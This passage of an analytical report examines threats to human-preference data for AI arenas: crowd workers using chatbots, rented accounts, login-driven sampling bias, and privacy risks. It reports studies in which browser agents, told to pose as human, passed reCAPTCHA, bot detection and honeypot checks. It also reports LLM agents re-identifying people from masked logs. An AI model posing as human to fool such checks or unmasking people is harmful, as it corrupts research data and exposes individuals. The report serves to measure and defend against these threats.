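The related addresses differ only in the last of their four numbers. Strangers from all over the United States would rarely share so much of an address, so a few people may have been running many of the accounts. CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes an earlier group who used server farms to hide their location. Their answers were poor on every measure, but none of them failed a CAPTCHA or set off a honeypot, a trap that only software should trigger. They were apparently real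 people in a different place from the one they claimed.

Everyone in Xu and Malkin's study had a persistent account and a good record, and the MTurk participants had at least 100 approved tasks each, but that did not protect the MTurk data. Prolific had a better result, and it advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). The experiment can't show whether the identity checks caused the better result, because the platforms also attract different workers and handle complaints differently.

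Stopping AI use would not necessarily have made the MTurk survey's answers usable either. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk participants, at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Some people had probably been using chatbots to hide that they weren't trying.

### Most AI help comes from a few accounts

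AI use seems to be much rarer across Prolific as a whole. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and donated their chat histories. They matched the chats with records of 712,930 completed Prolific tasks from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 7,100 of those tasks, or 1%. In 40% of the 7,100, the worker consulted it only once.

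Xu and Malkin's 8% doesn't necessarily conflict with Sehgal and colleagues' 1%. The lower end of Xu and Malkin's range is 3%, and their survey had several open questions, which make AI use more likely, whereas Sehgal and colleagues covered studies of all kinds. In text-heavy crowd work, reported use approaches a third, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026). Sehgal and colleagues' 1% could also be too low. About three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect those chats. People who automate surveys or rent out their accounts probably wouldn't volunteer their records to a university.

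Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Those 21 averaged about 217 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than seven. Without them, the share of assisted submissions would fall from 1% to 0.4%.

This concentration makes persistent identifiers useful. Suppose a check catches a fifth of assisted submissions and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Over all 712,930 submissions, it would raise about 1,420 correct flags and 710 false ones. A third of the flags would be wrong, so it would be unfair to punish someone for a single flag. But the 21 heavy users would average more than 40 flags each, and the other workers about three. A platform could therefore find the heavy users by adding up flags by account, but a researcher who sees only one submission from each person could not.

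Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers this way, by combining evidence from many studies. This method would work less well on an arena. Their workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, while half of the accounts on 3D Arena cast eight votes or fewer.

### Why a good approval record means little

The approval rate, which Xu and Malkin used to screen participants, is little help in detecting AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, clients approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Instructions explicitly prohibited AI for 60 of the assisted submissions that had a payment decision, and clients approved all 60.

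At those rates, a worker with 1,750 submissions would have about five rejections if they never used AI and about seven if they used it every time. Their approval rate would fall below 98% only after more than 35 rejections, so a filter at that level would let both kinds of worker through.

One reason is that clients often don't notice. Another is that those who do notice may not tell the platform. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from AI, and they reported the following responses, with some people giving several:

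| Response to suspected AI use | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Removed the answers from the data | 25 |
| Rejected the submission | 17 |
| Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Flagged or reported the worker on the platform | 7 |
| Took no action against the worker | 13 |

Removing an answer protects one dataset but doesn't change the worker's record, so the worker still looks reliable to the next client. Researchers have good reasons to be lenient, because the signs of AI use are uncertain and a rejection costs the worker money. Xu and Malkin paid every participant, including the 41 they had flagged on MTurk.

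They argue that platforms should make it easier to report suspected AI use and should stop people from escaping a bad reputation by opening a new account. An arena doesn't approve or reject votes, but the same problem can arise when it trusts accounts for being old, because an account that has voted carelessly for a year is as old as one that has voted carefully.

### Can an account holder leave the work to an agent?

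An agent is a program that pairs a language model with software for clicking and typing in a browser, so it can complete a survey without help. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each take the same survey 40 times in January and February 2026. Three used freely downloadable models and ran on one powerful desktop computer. The table shows six of the nine. The reCAPTCHA column refers to a Google service that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks, and the last column refers to a checkbox that people can't see.

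| Agent | Cost per survey | Median time | Failed reCAPTCHA | Ticked the invisible box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B (fully open) | Electricity only | 5.1 minutes | 30% | 50% |
| Devstral Small 2 (fully open) | Electricity only | 10.4 minutes | 8% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with open software | $0.04 | 2.4 minutes | 0% | 95% |
| Browser Use (commercial) | $0.05 | 1.2 minutes | 100% | 100% |
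| GPT Agent (commercial) | $0.50 | 8.1 minutes | 60% | 3% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite (commercial) | $1.81 | 7.6 minutes | 100% | 58% |

No single check caught all nine agents, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught none. People on Prolific earned £0.75 for this survey. At that rate, the fastest open agent could earn nearly £9 an hour if it passed every check and never ran out of surveys. An agent whose only running cost is electricity greatly weakens researchers' earlier argument that agents cost too much to be worth running for such small payments.

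Few people seem to be doing this yet. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents working alone make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. However, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been people who weren't paying attention. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes recent papers that attribute most of the poor answers in online studies to people.

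Some commercial agents also decline to take surveys. In Xu and Malkin's February 2026 tests, Google's Gemini agent refused all 90 times. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. But a person who wants to cheat can choose an agent that complies. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to pose as human, and the fully open agents never disclosed that they were AI.

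Rilla and colleagues suggest that platforms strengthen identity and account verification. CloudResearch already requires a government document and a matching selfie on its Connect platform, and says that an agent would need a stolen identity or a compromised account to get in. But it would be easier for the account's real owner to take the selfie and then start the agent.

### Would any of this show up in a single click?

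A vote for the better answer leaves much less evidence of who made it than a written reply does. Xu and Malkin's flags relied mainly on pasted text, and Velutharambath and colleagues asked only about written answers. In Rilla and colleagues' tests, text also separated agents from people best. Ratings and timing barely separated them, and the open agents came closer to human timing than the larger commercial ones. A hidden instruction to add certain words to an answer caught the open agents every time, but it works only where there is a text box.

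A site that records only clicks therefore lacks the best evidence. Chatbot arenas have some text because visitors write their own prompts, but voters on 3D Arena only choose between objects made from a fixed set of images. The invisible checkbox needs no text or login, and an arena could presumably hide a voting button in the same way. The hidden button would catch some agents until their operators learned to avoid it.

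Sehgal and colleagues' findings are more relevant to votes, because 52.6% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55.1% included AI help with something personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. So some people let ChatGPT choose for them. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open questions.

In February 2026, Prolific added a separate check for non-human behaviour on every question. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that clients get back twice the cost of a response if the check finds an agent. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a test by the company, the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result against known agents, but a check on how someone uses the browser is unlikely to catch a person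 who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on that answer.

Careless voters may not bother with a chatbot, since clicking at random is faster than copying two long answers into one. Of the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tried could answer it. The researchers suspect that these people used AI where they had to write and clicked carelessly elsewhere. However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk and 145 of the other 153 participants were on Prolific, so the gap could be another difference between the platforms.

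Annotators have more reason to ask a chatbot when a job requires written reasons or includes test questions with known answers. The resulting votes could also be harder to detect than random ones if the chatbot usually agrees with the majority. A developer who paid for human preferences would then be training a reward model on another model's preferences.

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) describes a test that uses only choices and numbers. The test asks questions that psychologists use to study errors in human judgement, such as how many two-person committees can be formed from ten people. A chatbot can easily calculate the answer, 45, but many people guess. The researchers trained software on the answers of 914 people, 12 language models and a system designed to imitate survey participants.

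Given a random person and a random AI system that it had not seen in training, the software would rate the AI as the more likely machine 99.3% of the time on average. Three questions worked as well as all eleven. An arena could ask them without requiring a login, but an agent's owner could answer them personally and leave the voting to the agent. Someone could also train a model to make human-like mistakes.

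### Who is using a rented account?

Someone other than the owner can also use an account. Companies hire thousands of contractors to evaluate chatbot answers. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that illicitly sold access to real and fake accounts for this work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the outlet reported them.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an undercover investigation of this market. Most of the accounts its reporters found were for Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI, but the groups also traded accounts for Prolific and other platforms. Outlier pays workers according to their country, so accounts from rich countries are worth more.

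A seller in Kenya asked a reporter for a Spanish phone number and photo ID to open such an account. The seller used a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another country. Outlier texted the reporter a code and then asked for the ID, but the reporter stopped there. If the reporter had continued, the ID and its owner would both have been real, but someone else would have done the work.

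Owners also rent out accounts for a share of the pay. The reporters advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings, and several people in Kenya replied. One said that the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%. One seller advertised an account that earned $35 an hour. For 20 hours of work on that account at the 40% rate, the worker would get $280 and the owner would get $420 without doing any of the work.

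Work done through someone else's account may still be good. One worker told the reporters that careful work was the way to avoid suspension, and a skilled mathematician in Nairobi can judge a proof as well as a skilled mathematician in Rome. But the country, language and background listed on the account are its owner's. If the Nairobi mathematician used an Italian's account, their choices would count as Italian in a study of how tastes differ between countries. If several people shared an account, a personal reward model would also mix their tastes.

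### What have identity checks achieved?

There is little evidence on how well identity checks stop this trade. The Kenyan seller claimed to produce ten working accounts a day, but the reporters could not confirm this. Another seller took $100 from them, asked for $50 more and never handed over an account, so advertisements are a poor guide to how many accounts are sold.

Checks after sign-up seem to catch some people. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he didn't know how it had detected them. An Outlier worker in Germany told the reporters that the company was banning many more people than before. Outlier says every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, but it would not say whether it could be certain who was doing the work. Business Insider reports that internal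 documents show Scale AI has struggled with duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years.

Identity checks probably make accounts more expensive. Comparitech found an average asking price of over $1,300 for accounts on Upwork, a freelancing platform, compared with a few cents or dollars for the phone-checked accounts discussed earlier. But part of that price reflects what a buyer can earn from the account, so it doesn't measure how hard the checks are to pass.

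To know who is working, a platform would have to keep checking identity during the work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the campaign group noyb filed five privacy complaints in Europe in October 2026 over Outlier's monitoring and identity checks. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

### How payment changes the incentive

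People rent and buy these accounts because the accounts earn money, and extra accounts are useful when the platform limits how many tasks each one can do. Payment may also encourage owners to use AI themselves, since a worker who earns a fixed amount per judgement can earn more by judging faster. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on better-paid tasks, even after adjusting for how long the tasks took. This doesn't prove that higher pay causes more AI use, since better-paid tasks may also be harder.

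If an arena doesn't pay voters, people have little reason to rent an account to earn money, though developers and gamblers may still want one to influence the ranking. Someone who reaches the daily limit on free use of expensive models can also open a second account to keep chatting, and may vote honestly from both.

Credits for voting would create a stronger incentive, because each vote would earn something whether or not the voter had read the answers. If each vote earned a fixed credit, an agent could collect credits on its owner's verified account, and the owner could spend them on the models being judged.

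## Who stays away, and how do answers change, when a login is required?

Requiring a login turns away some honest visitors along with the cheats, and people who do log in may ask or vote differently. Much of the evidence on who leaves comes from wikis, websites that volunteers write together. Some wikis let people edit without an account for years before requiring one, and their records show every edit before and after the change.

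### What happened when 136 wikis required accounts

In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis on Wikia (now Fandom), a commercial host where volunteers write about subjects such as video games and television series. Wikia made accounts compulsory on each wiki at the request of its administrators or at least with their consent. The researchers searched a random tenth of the wikis and found no sign that anyone had announced the change beforehand.

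The researchers compared roughly eight weeks of edits on either side of the change. They fitted a separate trend line to each wiki, so that existing growth or decline would not count as an effect, and measured the sudden jump in the week of the change. They judged quality by what other editors did next. An edit counted as reverted if someone later undid it completely, and as kept otherwise. A stricter measure counted how many words survived, and for how many of the next seven versions of the page.

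| Per week on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |
| Reverted edits | 44 | 10 | −77% | −83% to −69% |
| Kept edits | 617 | 409 | −34% | −45% to −21% |
| Surviving words, counted once per version | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −56% to −30% |

The share of bad edits fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, which would look like a success on its own, but the typical wiki lost about six kept edits for every reverted edit it avoided. The rise in new accounts is the least certain result. It came mainly from a few large wikis, and the estimates show new accounts falling on 73 wikis and rising on only 60. Kept edits fell on 86 wikis and rose on 50.

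People who already had accounts also contributed less. The coefficients in the paper imply that they made about 37% fewer kept edits, although the new rule only required them to log in. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that edits by people without accounts, even clumsy ones, give regular contributors something to improve. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers defined this group. It includes people who joined in the week before the change but nobody who joined in the week after, so newcomers' edits drop out of the count when the rule takes effect.

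The study has no comparison group of wikis that stayed open, and Hill and Shaw do not claim that their results apply to wikis whose administrators never wanted the change.

### Requiring an account and asking for one

A larger site seems to have lost much less. Volunteers on the Portuguese Wikipedia voted to end editing without an account, and the rule took effect on October 4, 2020, according to the *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The foundation counted 50% fewer reverts and 20% more new accounts than a year earlier. Edits that were not reverted fell by only 3%, or by 7% excluding edits by automated programs.

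Bayer, in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, suggests why this result differs from Hill and Shaw's. The foundation's method was simpler, and a comparison with the previous year can miss a loss if editing would otherwise have grown. Wikipedia also gives new account holders help that people without accounts don't get, which may have made registering more worthwhile.

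The Wikimedia Foundation has also run experiments that invited people to register without requiring it. In *Asking anonymous editors to register*, Flaschen, Hammerstein and colleagues describe two tests from 2014. In the first, some people saw an invitation when they clicked "edit", others saw one after saving their edit, and a control group saw none. The second tested two new versions of the earlier invitation, one of which made it clearer that people could continue without an account. In 2026 the foundation tested a friendlier invitation on mobile phones against its existing one. The plan, set out in the foundation's *Logged-Out Warning Message*, was to divide visitors to ten Wikipedias evenly between the two.

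| What people saw | New accounts | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation before the edit, 2014 | +200% | −25% |
| Second test, less clear option to continue | +30% | −30% |
| Second test, clearer option to continue | +15% | −9% |
| Invitation after the edit, 2014 | Small gain | No loss |
| Friendlier invitation on phones, 2026 | +27% | No significant change |

The 2014 figures are for the English Wikipedia. According to Walling (2014), the product manager who announced the results, the early invitation tripled registrations on the German Wikipedia as well and quadrupled them on the French and Italian ones. The 2026 figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Scale updated logged-out edit warning on mobile to all wikis* (2026), which does not report how large a loss the test could have missed.

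Some people in these tests gave up even though they didn't have to register. Flaschen and colleagues suspect that many thought an account had become compulsory, which fits with fewer people giving up when the invitation was clearer. Timing also mattered, so an arena that invited people to log in after their vote would probably keep the vote, but it would still have to accept votes from people who ignored the invitation.

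The sign-up step also seems to drive people away more than the persistent code does. In November 2025, Wikipedia's English and Spanish editions and two related sites began automatically giving a temporary account to anyone who edits without registering. The Wikimedia Foundation compared the 30 days before the change with the 30 days after it, and with the same dates in earlier years, and found no significant change in registrations or edits. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but an arena could try temporary accounts to link a visitor's votes without a login page.

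### Is a vote like an edit?

Some arena visitors have a stronger reason to log in than wiki editors do, because they get free answers from good models, while editors donate their work. But a visitor with one quick question can easily take it to another chatbot. Logging in with an existing Google account is also faster than filling in a registration form, and Hill and Shaw expect that a smoother sign-up would change the effects they found. However, 3D Arena visitors without a Hugging Face account still have to create one before they can vote.

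The loss among existing account holders is the finding least likely to carry over to chatbot voting. Wiki editors react to each other's work, but someone comparing two unnamed chatbots does not need to see anyone else's votes. A drop in anonymous voting should therefore do little to discourage regular voters, unless they come partly for a busy leaderboard.

Citizen science offers a closer comparison, because volunteers classify material that researchers give them, and each judgement takes little time. Hill and Shaw cite a 2016 study by Jay and colleagues in which a citizen science site received over 60% more classifications when it did not require accounts. Requiring accounts would therefore reduce such a site's classifications by more than 37%, close to the 34% fall in kept edits on the wikis. An arena might lose a similar share of its votes, but the Portuguese result is a reason not to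 assume that the loss is always about a third.

### How a login can reverse a result

Losing a third of the votes makes a ranking less precise, but biases it only if the people who leave have different preferences from those who stay.

Suppose 1,000 people visit an arena, each of whom would cast one vote between models A and B. Of these, 200 already have the account that the site plans to require, and 60% of them prefer A. Of the other 800, 45% prefer A. If everyone votes, A gets 120 votes from the first group and 360 from the second, or 48% in total, and B wins. When the site introduces the login, all the account holders stay and some of the others leave.

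| Others who leave | Votes left | Votes for A | Share for A | Bradley–Terry lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 480 | 48% | −0.08 |
| Half | 600 | 300 | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 400 | 210 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.41 |

Nobody has changed their mind, voted carelessly or cheated, but A now wins if more than half of the others leave. The size of the error follows from a short formula:

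error = (account holders' share of votes after the login − their share before) × (their preference for A − the others' preference for A)

When three quarters of the voters without accounts leave, account holders go from 20% of the votes to 50%. Multiplying that 30-point change by the 15-point difference in preference between the two groups gives 4.5 points, which is how much A's share rises, from 48% to 52.5%. If the two groups had the same preferences, A's share would stay the same no matter how many people left. If the site instead lost 34% of its votes, all from people without accounts, A would get 49.5%, and B would still win, but by one point instead of four.

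More votes do not fix this. If only account holders vote, 50 votes would typically give A about 60%, with a margin of error of 14 points either way, a range that includes the correct 48%. With 20,000 votes, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points and the range no longer includes 48%. The estimate stays about 12 points too high because the added votes also come only from account holders.

### Voters who hold developer accounts

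Almost anyone might have a Google account, but an account with Hugging Face, or with GitHub, where programmers share code, is more likely to belong to someone who builds software or follows AI closely. A site that accepts only Hugging Face or GitHub logins therefore selects voters partly by occupation.

If a login requirement leaves a chatbot arena with a larger share of developers, its ranking could change in two ways. Developers probably ask more questions about code, so a model that programs well would appear in more battles that suit it. They may also judge the same answer differently. A programmer might like a terse reply with a command to copy, while a beginner would want each step explained. Ranking models separately on coding and other questions can correct for the first effect but not the second, because beginners' votes are still missing on the kinds of questions they ask.

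3D Arena uses a fixed set of images, so its login requirement can change whose tastes are recorded but not the questions. It is hard to guess which way this would shift the results, since the site's voters seem to judge objects differently from professional animators.

Different groups of raters can disagree. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites earlier work in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated generated text very differently than school teachers did. But that comparison does not measure how much Hugging Face users differ from everyone else, and the error in a ranking depends on that difference.

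A login also turns away people who prefer not to identify themselves. Many websites, for example, restrict people who use Tor, software that hides a user's network address. The Community Data Science Collective's *Tor users* describes research in which Tor users mostly made ordinary, uncontroversial edits. An arena that blocked such visitors would presumably lose many harmless votes, and perhaps the questions that people ask only when they feel anonymous.

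### When can weighting repair the sample?

If some members of the group that mostly leaves still vote, a site can give their votes more weight. In the example, when three quarters of the others leave, the remaining 200 stand in for the original 800. Weighting each of their votes by four gives 120 + 4 × 90 = 480 votes for A out of 1,000, which restores the correct 48%.

The correction gives a few people's choices so much weight that the 400 remaining votes carry about as much information as 294 equally weighted ones. It also works only under three conditions.

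To reweight votes to correct for the people a login turns away, the site has to know what share of the target population each group makes up. It can count visitors who leave at the login page, but if the ranking is meant to represent everyone who uses chatbots, the site's own visitors are the wrong population to match. It also has to know which group each voter belongs to. Once a login is required, every voter has an account, so the site would need to ask about occupation or check whether the account existed before the voter arrived.

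The hardest condition to check is that the people who stayed resemble those who left. Someone who opens a Hugging Face account to vote may be more like a developer than the average visitor is. If the 200 who stayed prefer A 55% of the time instead of 45%, weighting gives A 56%. The correct figure is 48% and the unweighted one is 57.5%, so weighting removes only a little of the error. If all 800 leave, weighting can't help, because they leave no votes to weight.

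A site can study the effect of a login much more easily before it requires one. Arena, for example, could compare how people with and without accounts vote in text battles on the same pairs of models and the same kinds of question. If the difference is small, turning away people without accounts could do little to skew the results, however many were lost.

### Are people more honest when nobody knows who they are?

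A login may also affect the people who stay. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that users may behave differently once they can no longer assume they are anonymous, but it does not measure the change. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem, and their experiments have produced conflicting results.

People may hide embarrassing facts if they think others can connect them to their answers. For example, more people say they voted in an election than official records show. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick tested the item count technique, which lets people answer secretly. One random group hears a list of, say, four harmless statements, and each member reports only how many are true. A second group hears the same list plus "I voted". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.5, about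 60% of people voted, though almost no one's answer reveals whether they did. In a national telephone survey, this method produced a significantly lower turnout estimate than a direct question. Results from online surveys, which are more like an arena, have been mixed.

Removing a login requirement would not make every visitor candid. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people substantially under-reported both LGBT identity and anti-gay views even when they answered anonymously and in private.

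Some evidence also suggests that people answer more carefully when someone might check. When Hanmer, Banks and White told some survey participants that they would compare answers with public voting records, false claims of having voted became less common. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) ran three studies with college students and found that complete anonymity sometimes led them to admit more undesirable things, but consistently made their answers less accurate and increased shortcuts such as answering without much thought. More admissions therefore don't prove more honesty, since some may be careless answers.

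Accountability may help arenas less than it helps surveys. Researchers can check survey answers about election turnout against public records. Arena voters who log in know that the site can recognise their accounts, but nobody can prove that they really preferred the other response. How much more carefully they vote probably depends on whether they believe the site checks their choices, for instance by showing some pairs twice.

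Embarrassment is more likely to affect what people ask than how they vote. Few people mind admitting which of two condolence letters they prefer, but someone logged in with a Google account might not ask about a rash, a debt or an affair. The ranking could then rest on a narrower set of questions even if every vote were sincere. The vote itself can be revealing when the question is political and the two answers take different sides. On 3D Arena, voters write no prompts and have little to hide, so any effect on candour is probably small.

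### Hotel reviews from guests and from anyone

Hotel reviews can look different depending on whether a site checks its reviewers. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia, collected in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months.

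| Average per hotel | TripAdvisor (anyone) | Expedia (paying guests) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 120 | 42 |
| Star rating | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| One- and two-star reviews | 25% | 15% |
| Five-star reviews | 31% | 44% |

TripAdvisor, the open site, had nearly three times as many reviews as Expedia, and they were harsher. Fake reviews could explain some of this, but the two sites also attract different people, so the researchers looked at which hotels had the largest gaps rather than treating the whole gap as fraud. An independent hotel with a small owner has more to gain from faking reviews than a branch of a large chain, where a scandal would damage many hotels at once. If owners write fake reviews, these independent hotels should look unusually good on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, and their neighbours unusually bad.

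The researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next door to such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. Their method cannot identify individual fake reviews, and it relies on the assumption that users of the two sites value independent hotels equally.

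Fake reviews on this scale are too few to explain why TripAdvisor's ratings are lower. If a hotel had 120 reviews averaging 3.52 stars, removing six fake one-star reviews would raise its average to 3.65, still well below 3.95. Removing fake five-star reviews would lower it. The estimates cover only the extra fakes at certain hotels, so the total could be higher. But much of the gap may reflect who writes on each site, or how people write when their reviews are linked to their bookings. The data cannot separate these explanations, and a lower average is not necessarily less accurate.

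Expedia's rule is also much stricter than a login. Posting a fake review there means paying for a hotel night and leaving a credit card record, while a phone-checked account can cost 26 cents. The booking makes it likely that the reviewer has stayed at the hotel, while a Google login provides no comparable evidence that a voter has read either answer.

### How an arena could measure the effect

None of these studies measures how requiring a login affects votes between AI models, so the size of the effect is still unknown. A site could measure it by requiring a login from a random half of its new visitors and letting the other half vote without one.

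The comparison should use a fixed set of prompts as well as the visitors' own. A difference in which model wins on the fixed prompts would come from the voters, but on visitors' own prompts it could also come from a change in what people ask. The site could check for such a change by comparing topics. It would need about 4,400 independent votes from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in one model's share of the votes. If the login drove away a third of visitors, the site would have to show the login page to about 6,600 people to get 4,400 votes, assuming one vote each.

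This experiment would measure the total effect of the login but would not separate the loss of some voters from a change in the behaviour of the rest. To separate these effects, the site could randomly assign half of the people who have already logged in to a session that it does not link to their accounts, and tell them so. Both halves would contain the same kinds of people, so any difference in their questions or votes would come from knowing that the site was keeping a record.

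## Can each person be counted once without giving up privacy?

To count each person once, a site has to recognise returning visitors, usually by storing each visitor's votes under one code. That code also links everything the visitor typed, so a record without a name can still reveal who wrote it. Scrambling network addresses reduces this risk a little. Some newer credentials go further by letting visitors prove that they are one person without revealing who they are.

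### How do harmless prompts add up to a name?

Suppose an arena publishes its prompts and votes with a code for each voter, and one code has four prompts over two months:

- a letter to a landlord in a named town about a broken boiler
- a lesson plan on volcanoes for nine-year-olds
- advice on replacing a harp string
- how soon to tell an employer about a pregnancy

Any tenant in the town could have written about the boiler, and without the code, the four prompts could have come from four people. The code shows that one person wrote them all. If the town has 200,000 adults, of whom 1 in 100 teaches young children and 1 in 1,000 plays the harp, only about two are likely to do both. A school web page about a harp recital could show which of them wrote the prompts. The question about pregnancy contains no clue to its author, but because it has the same code, a stranger who finds that page learns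 that this teacher may be pregnant.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an AI agent that combined clues from masked logs of real ChatGPT conversations and correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 people. This is a single confirmed case in a very small group, but a company's private arena for its own staff might not have many more participants.

### How often do such attacks succeed?

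In a classic example, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers in 2006, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that an attacker could find someone's record by knowing just a few films that the person had rated, perhaps from a conversation or a public review. Software scores every record by how well it matches what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated, and accepts the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best.

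Eight movie ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days were enough to uniquely identify 99% of Netflix records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. The researchers also used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users. These records revealed the users' apparent political views.

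Votes between unnamed models are harder to exploit in this way, because people rarely post them elsewhere under their own names. An outsider would have little to compare with a 3D Arena voting history, unless the published data included exact times and the outsider knew when someone had voted. Prompts are a greater privacy risk, and language models have made it much easier to search them for clues about who wrote them.

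In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had the agent search the web for the author. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. These users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

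Longer records are easier to match. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match users across the sets. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were right, the software found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Removing names from the text gives limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people. They took a sample of interviews that AI models could trace to the right person and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. But they had chosen people with a public presence online. When they searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they found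 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when checked.

Each invented interview contains about 800 words from the interviewee. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the user writes 45 words in the median conversation, so about 18 such conversations would contain as much text as one interview. Most arena visitors cast far fewer than 18 votes, so the risk is probably greatest for regular voters, who are also the most useful to researchers.

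### Would deleting the codes be enough?

Even if a site published prompts without voter codes, someone might still work out which ones came from the same person. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on WildChat and on conversations between programmers and coding agents. Their software represented each conversation's content as a list of numbers, then looked for the most similar conversation by a known user.

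The software correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of the programmers, although there were only about 30 programmers to match. At the same setting, it wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier conversations in the data. In a WildChat release with equal numbers of new and returning users, an attacker would therefore get at least one false match for every correct one. Rewriting the prompts in a different style made little difference, because the topics stayed the same.

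A match of this kind connects an anonymous prompt to an earlier record, which may or may not include a name. Deleting the codes therefore helps, especially for people who ask about many different things, but their prompts might still be linked to each other.

Wrong guesses can also do harm, because a company that relied on them could badly misdescribe an arena's voters. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the messages. After the researchers removed messages in which people stated their age, gender or country, a language model still guessed these traits, but it mistook half of the women for men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over.

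### What does Arena keep, and what does it share?

A Google login lets the site store a visitor's name and email address beside their prompts. People tend to use the same email address across sites, so two sites that compared their user lists could recognise the same person.

Arena says in its privacy policy of September 2025 that it de-identifies data by removing information that makes users identifiable, and that it will not try to reverse this. According to its FAQ, Arena de-identifies everything it shares publicly or with model developers. But Arena also says in the policy that it may publish data from the service, including personal information, and warns visitors not to enter anything they wouldn't want to be public.

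Arena can easily delete an email address from a file, but automatic filters may miss a name in a prompt, or clues like the harp and the lesson plan. Arena's promise not to re-identify anyone doesn't bind a stranger who downloads the file.

### How does EU law treat a coded record?

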